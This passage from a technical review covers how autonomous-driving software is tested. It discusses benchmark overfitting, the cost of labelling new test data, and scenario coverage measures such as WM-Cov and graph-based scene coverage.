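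DomainBed limits this effect in its test-domain comparison by allowing each method only 20 checks and using only the final version from each training run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another remedy: adding random noise to each score before the developer sees it. The noise makes small, lucky improvements harder to chase, but it also hides small real ones.

Simulators offer a remedy, because a new seed produces new traffic in a few seconds. The new scenes still use the same towns, car models and weather effects, so a developer can keep tuning to them without noticing. New real images are better but slow to label. At ACDC's labelling rate, replacing its 2,000 test images would take about 6,600 hours.

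Reusing old datasets in a new way does not help either. After the disappointing result on new datasets, Zaveri compared ten selection rules on all four datasets and found none that met the study's standard for further testing. A rule that met the standard would still have needed confirmation on another dataset, because the results on these four had already influenced the choice.

### Measuring what a set of tests covers

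Randomly chosen drives leave gaps. For example, they are unlikely to include enough roundabouts (*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). Coverage measures are meant to reveal such gaps. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) reports that engineers usually count the levels covered for each factor separately, or for combinations of two or three factors.

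*WM-Cov* (2026) combines the first two counts for tests in learned simulators:

coverage = α × (weighted average coverage of single factors) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between coverage of single levels and coverage of pairs. In the five-factor example, four tests are enough to include every level once, but they cover only 40 of the 160 pairs. With α = 0.5, their combined coverage is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 25% = 62.5%. The 16 tests in the table reach 100%, even though they include only a quarter of the triples. *WM-Cov* applies the formula to factors such as the kind of interaction, the level of risk, the car's behaviour and the type of failure. It also records whether each simulated result is valid enough to count as evidence.

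The number of road users changes from scene to scene, so traffic is hard to describe with a list of factors. Mühlenstädt and Bause draw each scene as a graph, with a point for every road user and lines showing who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is oncoming. They then measure coverage in two ways. The first is to draw patterns by hand, such as two cars in one lane with a third beside them, and calculate the share of road users that fit a pattern. The second is to use a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that a tester can look for groups of scenes that are missing from the simulated tests. They tried both on simulated scenes from CARLA and real ones from the Argoverse 2 dataset. The hand-drawn patterns are easier to interpret, but the network can pick out unusual scenes that nobody has described. However, it may place two scenes close together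 even though they differ in a detail that matters for safety.

High coverage is useful only if it helps to find failures. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, cites evidence that tests covering more of a network's internal activity don't always find more faults. It therefore runs a complete set of tests first, then judges each smaller set by how many of the known failures it misses. A developer of driving software could do the same in simulation by running all 1,024 combinations on one version of the software and checking how many of the failures the sets of 16 and 64 tests would have caught. The result might differ for the next version, so the developer would need to repeat the full run periodically.

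A coverage measure can only include factors that someone has thought of. The 16 tests above have four levels of rain but no standing water, so they could reach 100% coverage without showing how a car behaves at a flooded road. Developers can find factors to add in accident reports, remote operators' logs and unusual scenes from the fleet. Before adding a new factor to the training data, they can use it to test how the current model handles something unfamiliar.
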